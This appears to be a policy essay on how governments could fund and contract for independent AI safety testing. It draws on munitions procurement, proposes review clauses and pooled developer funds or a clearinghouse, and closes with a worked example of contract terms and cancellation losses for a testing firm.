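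Some of the largest figures are ceilings. Raytheon's contract for AMRAAM air-to-air missiles is worth up to $20.7 billion (Scanlon 2026, *Pentagon awards Raytheon up to $20.7 billion to nearly double AMRAAM production*). It covers five years plus two options, and the two sides have yet to agree on a price (Großwald 2026, *AMRAAM*). Such a contract is "undefinitized", meaning that work can start before the final terms are set. In October the Navy also awarded Raytheon $24.4 billion for SM-6 missiles (Stone 2026, *US Navy awards RTX’s Raytheon $24.4B for SM-6 missiles amid stockpile concerns*), but the size of an award doesn't show how much Congress has already funded.

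In early December the department's top purchasing official, Michael Duffey, said that most of the framework deals still had undefinitized contracts, meaning their final terms had not been agreed, and that the first final contracts were days away. Defense Daily's *Definitized Contracts For Mult-Year Munitions Deals Coming Soon, Duffey Says* reported his remarks and added that the White House budget director no longer expected to reach a planned $1.5 trillion defence budget through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority. It is therefore still unclear how much of the seven-year expansion Congress will pay for.

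#### Why companies invested anyway

The head of General Dynamics' munitions unit said it was "already investing ahead of demand" in equipment and materials. Lockheed started work on a new munitions centre in Arkansas on the day it signed the THAAD agreement. Neither example shows how much the company spent or whether it would have spent the money without the agreements.

The companies also had other reasons to expect sales. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, estimated that the US had used up about 65% of its pre-war Patriot interceptors. About half of the current production of the latest type goes to allies. In the investment condition, both q and O were high before anyone signed. A firm that makes AI tests has no depleted stockpile to signal future demand and few foreign governments waiting to buy, so it would need more assurance from the contract itself.

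### Keeping a firm promise from locking in a weak test

An AI test may be useful for less than seven months, while an interceptor that meets today's specification will probably still be useful in seven years. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that tests saturate, meaning that the best models all score near the top and the test no longer distinguishes between them.

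Evaluators doubt many current tests even before the tests go out of date. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR that it's very hard to know whether a test's results hold outside its particular settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations were becoming less accurate as systems grew more complex. An agency that committed to buying one of these tests for five years could end up paying for reassuring results that mean little.

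A long contract can also protect an assessor that has lost its independence. Its staff may own shares in a developer or hope to work for one, even if the government guarantees the assessor's income. The assessor also has a reason to defend its old test, because it is paid to run it. NTIA recommended that the government build its own capacity to evaluate AI and act as a backstop for private auditors. An agency with that capacity could check an assessor's results before renewing the contract.

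#### Review clauses

A review clause lets the agency change the test without cancelling the payment. For example, an agency's $2 million-a-year contract with a testing firm could allocate $1.4 million to keeping a skilled team and a secure test environment ready, and $600,000 to the test itself. Every six months, a panel of outside experts would check whether the questions had leaked, whether nearly all models now passed, and whether the test had missed a fault that later caused an incident.

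If the panel found such a problem, the agency could order a replacement. The firm would keep receiving the $1.4 million while it built one. If the new version failed a blind trial after, say, nine months, the agency could end the contract without a charge.

The clause also needs a limit on changes, to prevent hold-up. For example, the firm might have to replace up to a third of the test each year for its normal fee and be paid extra for replacing more. Many federal contracts already work somewhat like this, since the government can change the specification within the contract's general scope but must adjust the price. The standard terms for commercial products instead require both sides to agree to any change.

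Firms also need to know roughly what will stay the same. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could keep their detailed tests classified while publishing a simpler measure that developers could use to judge whether to expect a review. A purchase contract could similarly commit the agency to the danger the test must detect and how the test will be scored, while allowing the test questions to change.

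### Proposals for AI assessment

#### A fund that developers pay into

A government promise matters less if the money comes from elsewhere. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading company. Five such companies would together provide $50 million to $250 million, compared with CAISI's $10 million budget.

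An independent non-profit would run the fund, partly to reduce the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool their money. The non-profit would set minimum qualifications for assessors and move them to a different developer after a fixed period. Rotation makes assessors less likely to become too close to a developer, but it also gives them less reason to build tools for one company's models. The fund could avoid this problem by supporting tools that work on every developer's models and rotating only the people who run them.

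The most serious objection is that developers could stop paying when they disliked the results. Koivula and Tlaie would separate the assessor from the company it assesses, but their fund would still depend on a handful of companies that had joined by choice. Without waiting for Congress, companies could address this by signing a binding contract to contribute for five years and paying the first two years at once. It is unclear whether they would sign. According to the newsletter fathomai, in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Anthropic has called for pooled funding and for safeguards against developers shopping for a friendly auditor, but calling for a fund requires much less of a company than committing money to one.

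Money also doesn't guarantee that evaluators get access. OpenAI recently fired three employees over their handling of sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to have a protected way to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate, but a voluntary fund would have trouble imposing those penalties on its own contributors.

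#### An evaluation clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists proposed a more official version in September 2026. Congress would create a non-profit clearinghouse to accredit AI auditors, collect fees from developers and pay the auditors from a common pool. CAISI would approve the clearinghouse's standards and fees. Larger developers would pay higher fees, but the clearinghouse would pay auditors based on the work they did, regardless of the developer's fee.

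A lottery or rota would assign auditors to developers, so that neither the developer nor the clearinghouse's staff could pick a lenient auditor. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a similar system for credit ratings, but the commission decided not to set it up.

Joining would be voluntary at first, but the federation wants the government to require these audits from AI companies that sell to agencies or through FedRAMP. That requirement would bring money into the pool, but only from developers that want government sales.

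The strongest objection is that an administration that wanted to go easy on a favoured developer could press CAISI to weaken the standards for every auditor. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and that, according to two former officials, the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The federation partly accepts the objection, saying that CAISI lacks the independent culture of the Securities and Exchange Commission and that a new regulator should eventually take over. It also argues that the lottery would leave little room for favouritism, but the lottery protects only the choice of auditor, not the standards the auditor applies.

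The lottery also weakens the incentive for private investment. If ten accredited auditors share the work equally, one that spends $2 million on a better test gets no more assignments than one that barely qualified. Tiered accreditation, which the federation also proposes, would restore some of the incentive if the higher tiers received harder, better-paid work. The clearinghouse would pay only after an audit was complete, so small groups would also need enough cash to cover their costs until then.

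#### Published criteria for trusted partners

The "trusted partners" that get early access to models under Executive Order 14409 use the models rather than assess them. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) includes an October memo pointing out that the order doesn't specify how a company can qualify.

The memo proposes four published criteria for partners. A partner would need a record of useful work in a critical sector, adequate security, and a system for logging how it used the model. Its commercial advantage from early access should match the public benefit. Writing the criteria would cost about $2.5 million, and updating them might cost less than $1 million a year.

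Published criteria would make it safer for a company to invest in qualifying. A small water company that knew the security standard could work out the cost of meeting it. Without published criteria, it might spend the money and then lose its place to a company with better connections.

The criterion comparing commercial advantage with public benefit is the weakest, because officials have no obvious way to measure either and could use it to justify almost any choice. The federation would reduce this risk by inviting public comments on a draft and reassessing partners regularly. It would also forbid officials from choosing a partner because of its business relationship with the developer. Rejected companies would at least know which criterion they had failed, though they might still disagree with the judgement.

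The same memo proposes hiring federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to test models against the order's classified benchmarks. The National Security Agency now both helps set the benchmarks and decides which models meet them. The proposed assessors would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. At 15 to 30 evaluations a year, the later costs come to between about $700,000 and $3.3 million per evaluation.

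These centres depend on the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA, so they would not be fully independent of the agency whose judgement they were checking. The federation replies that having a separate organisation produce the evidence is still an improvement. But the arrangement would do little to attract private capital, because the government would pay for the work directly and specialist testing firms would lose a possible customer.

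### An illustrative contract

Suppose an agency wants a shared tool that can test any developer's model for dangerous behaviour. A specialist firm can build it for $5 million. The agency expects to order 40 tests at $400,000 each, and each costs the firm $200,000 to run. If the agency orders all 40, the firm earns $8 million after the cost of running them, which leaves a profit of $3 million after paying for the tool.

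In the basic version of the contract, the agency orders tests when it wants them, has no meaningful minimum and owns the tool. If it orders nothing, the firm loses $5 million. A firmer version adds four terms:

- The agency pays $1.5 million when a prototype passes a blind trial, by which time the firm has spent $2 million. It gets this money back through a $100,000 discount on each of the last 15 tests.
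- The agency must buy at least five tests once the tool is finished.
- The agency pays a $1 million charge if it cancels for its own reasons. The charge falls by $100,000 with each test after the fifth.
- The firm can sell the finished tool elsewhere, which would bring in another $500,000 in profit.

If the agency cancels as soon as the tool is finished, the firm has received the $1.5 million and earns $1 million from the five guaranteed tests. It also collects the $1 million charge and earns $500,000 from other customers. Its loss is

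$5 million − $1.5 million − $1 million − $1 million − $0.5 million = $1 million

The table gives the loss for cancellations at other times.

| When the government cancels | Loss under the basic contract | Loss under the firmer contract |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the prototype trial | $2.0 million | $1.0 million |
| When the tool is finished, before any tests | $5.0 million | $1.0 million |
| After 10 tests | $3.0 million | $0.5 million |
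| After 15 tests | $2.0 million | 0 |

In the first case the firm has no finished tool to sell or run, so it receives only the cancellation charge.

These terms strongly affect whether the firm builds the tool. Suppose the only risk is that the government cancels when the tool is finished. To break even, the firm needs at least a 62.5% chance that the purchase goes ahead under the basic contract, but only about 22% under the firmer one. At a 50% chance, it would refuse the basic contract and accept the firmer one, risking $3.5 million of its own money after the milestone payment.

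To make the promise credible, the agency would have to set aside $4.5 million when it signed: $1.5 million for the milestone, $2 million for the five tests and $1 million for the charge. If there were a 30% chance that the agency would cancel as soon as the tool was finished, its expected payment from cancelling would be $1.35 million (30% of $4.5 million), though part of that would buy tests it could use. The contract should also state that the agency owes the minimum even if it terminates for convenience. Otherwise the standard termination terms might leave the firm with much less.

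The firm would still bear the risk of doing bad work, because if the prototype failed its trial, the agency would owe nothing and the firm would lose the $2 million it had spent. Under the review clause, the agency could replace outdated questions but would still owe the five tests. Firms that lost the competition would get nothing from these terms and would have to hope the agency had offered a second contract.
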